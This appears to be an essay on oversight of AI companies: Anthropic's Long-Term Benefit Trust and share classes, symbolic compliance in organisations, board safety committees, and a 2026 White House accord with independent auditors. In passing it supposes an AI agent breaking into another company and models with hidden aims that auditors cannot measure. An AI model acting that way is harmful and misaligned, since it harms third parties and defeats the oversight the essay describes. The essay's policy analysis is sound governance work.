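Critics have long doubted that the trust could survive a serious conflict. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent. Any such power was probably in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

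Under the planned listing structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees vote on this through their Class E shares. The number of Class E shares an employee holds depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes have given up that part of their wealth. They may still want the share price to rise, since their charities would receive more.

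This protects the trust better from outside investors than from people inside the company. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and his staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, a similar alliance of founders and employees would have a formal route to the same result. That could be useful if the trustees made a serious mistake or someone pressured them, but dangerous if employees had come to see every delay as a threat to the company's lead, the attitude Zarkesh fears.

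The special shares protect the founders from being outvoted, but the founders also have large financial interests that could still influence their decisions. Amodei's reported holding of about 245 million shares was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which would leave Amodei with about $4 billion.

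Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that lower the value of their shares. When it first filed confidentially, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public purpose. Anthropic still completed the largest initial offering on record. Either investors didn't mind the restrictions much, or they didn't expect the trust to use its power often.

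The structure will change when most of the founders have gone and their special share expires. The Standard reports that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms. If shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year, an investor would need to win at least two ordinary elections in a row to take control. According to thezvi, the trust will largely run the company by then, because the employees' special shares will expire at the same time.

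### Structures adopted for legitimacy

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because others expect them, whether or not the structures improve the work. A school that hires certified teachers and follows an approved curriculum looks legitimate to parents and officials, who rarely check what happens in the classroom. If the official structure conflicts with practical needs, the organisation can keep it for outsiders to see while staff work as before, which sociologists call decoupling.

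Lauren Edelman later found a similar pattern in how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do. Many created anti-discrimination offices and complaint procedures, which showed they were paying attention to the law but didn't necessarily change who got hired. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Judges then increasingly treated these procedures as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked.

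Under a negligence rule, there is a serious risk that AI labs will set up safety committees only for legal protection. If a court accepted a committee as proof of proper care, a lab could reduce its liability by creating one that never objected to anything. The committee would then weaken one of the few financial reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

A body created for show can gain real influence, and the sociologists don't claim that every such structure is useless. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training sessions did little to bring more women and Black employees into management. Workplaces that made particular staff or a committee responsible for results did better, and their other programmes worked better too. A committee gives its members a reason to keep asking about a problem, and they may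 come to care about the job more than the executives who appointed them intended.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be an example of a committee that gained authority over time. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member, sceptics could reasonably have dismissed it as public relations. Within 17 months of its creation, it had an independent chair and powers that two attorneys general had endorsed. Officials would have found it harder to secure those powers if the committee had not already existed.

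### Matching the body to the harm

Advisory panels are best suited to addressing harms from a company's products. A psychologist who studies teenagers may recognise a danger that engineers miss, and she can explain it without access to secret models. These harms usually recur, so advice that takes a few weeks can still protect many people. If the company ignores her, she can tell the public, and customers can understand her concern. A panel would be even more useful if it could publish its advice without the company's permission.

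Publicity is a weaker threat when the problem is technical or the evidence would help an attacker. A panel that meets every few months can't respond in time to an agent that is breaking into another company. For catastrophic risks, a lab needs a board committee that can stop training and internal use as well as releases. It should get test results directly from the people who run the tests, and any member should be able to call an urgent meeting. An internal committee can find problems for the board committee and handle routine reviews.

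A trust is too far from the work to handle an emergency, but it can influence what kind of people sit on the board when one happens. It is also the best placed of the four to resist a gradual change in priorities, because investors don't choose the trustees. At Anthropic, that advantage depends on the founders and employees not overruling the trust.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of oversight: technical controls on models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the internal team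 and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes the committee responsible for overseeing fixes but gives it no explicit power to stop a model. The four commitments also don't mention publishing the auditors' findings.

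Anthropic and OpenAI already had board committees that could do this job, so the accord may change more at the other companies. Independence could be difficult at Meta and SpaceX, where Zuckerberg and Musk control most of the votes. A director who tried to block a release there would need the support of the person she was opposing to be re-elected.

There is no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose the firm that will judge it. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that this is a mistake. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their measurements.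 These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

AI audits are harder than pollution audits because there is no standard instrument for measuring a model's hidden aims, as there is for smoke. This makes an auditor's work difficult to recheck. But the labs could still pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

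The companies met administration officials on December 3 to discuss next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that same date, four months after the signing. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about that time.

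The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. If Congress does so, it could add the powers the committees now lack, much as the attorneys general did at OpenAI. It could also make Edelman's problem worse by treating a company that has a committee and an auditor as safe without checking what either has stopped.
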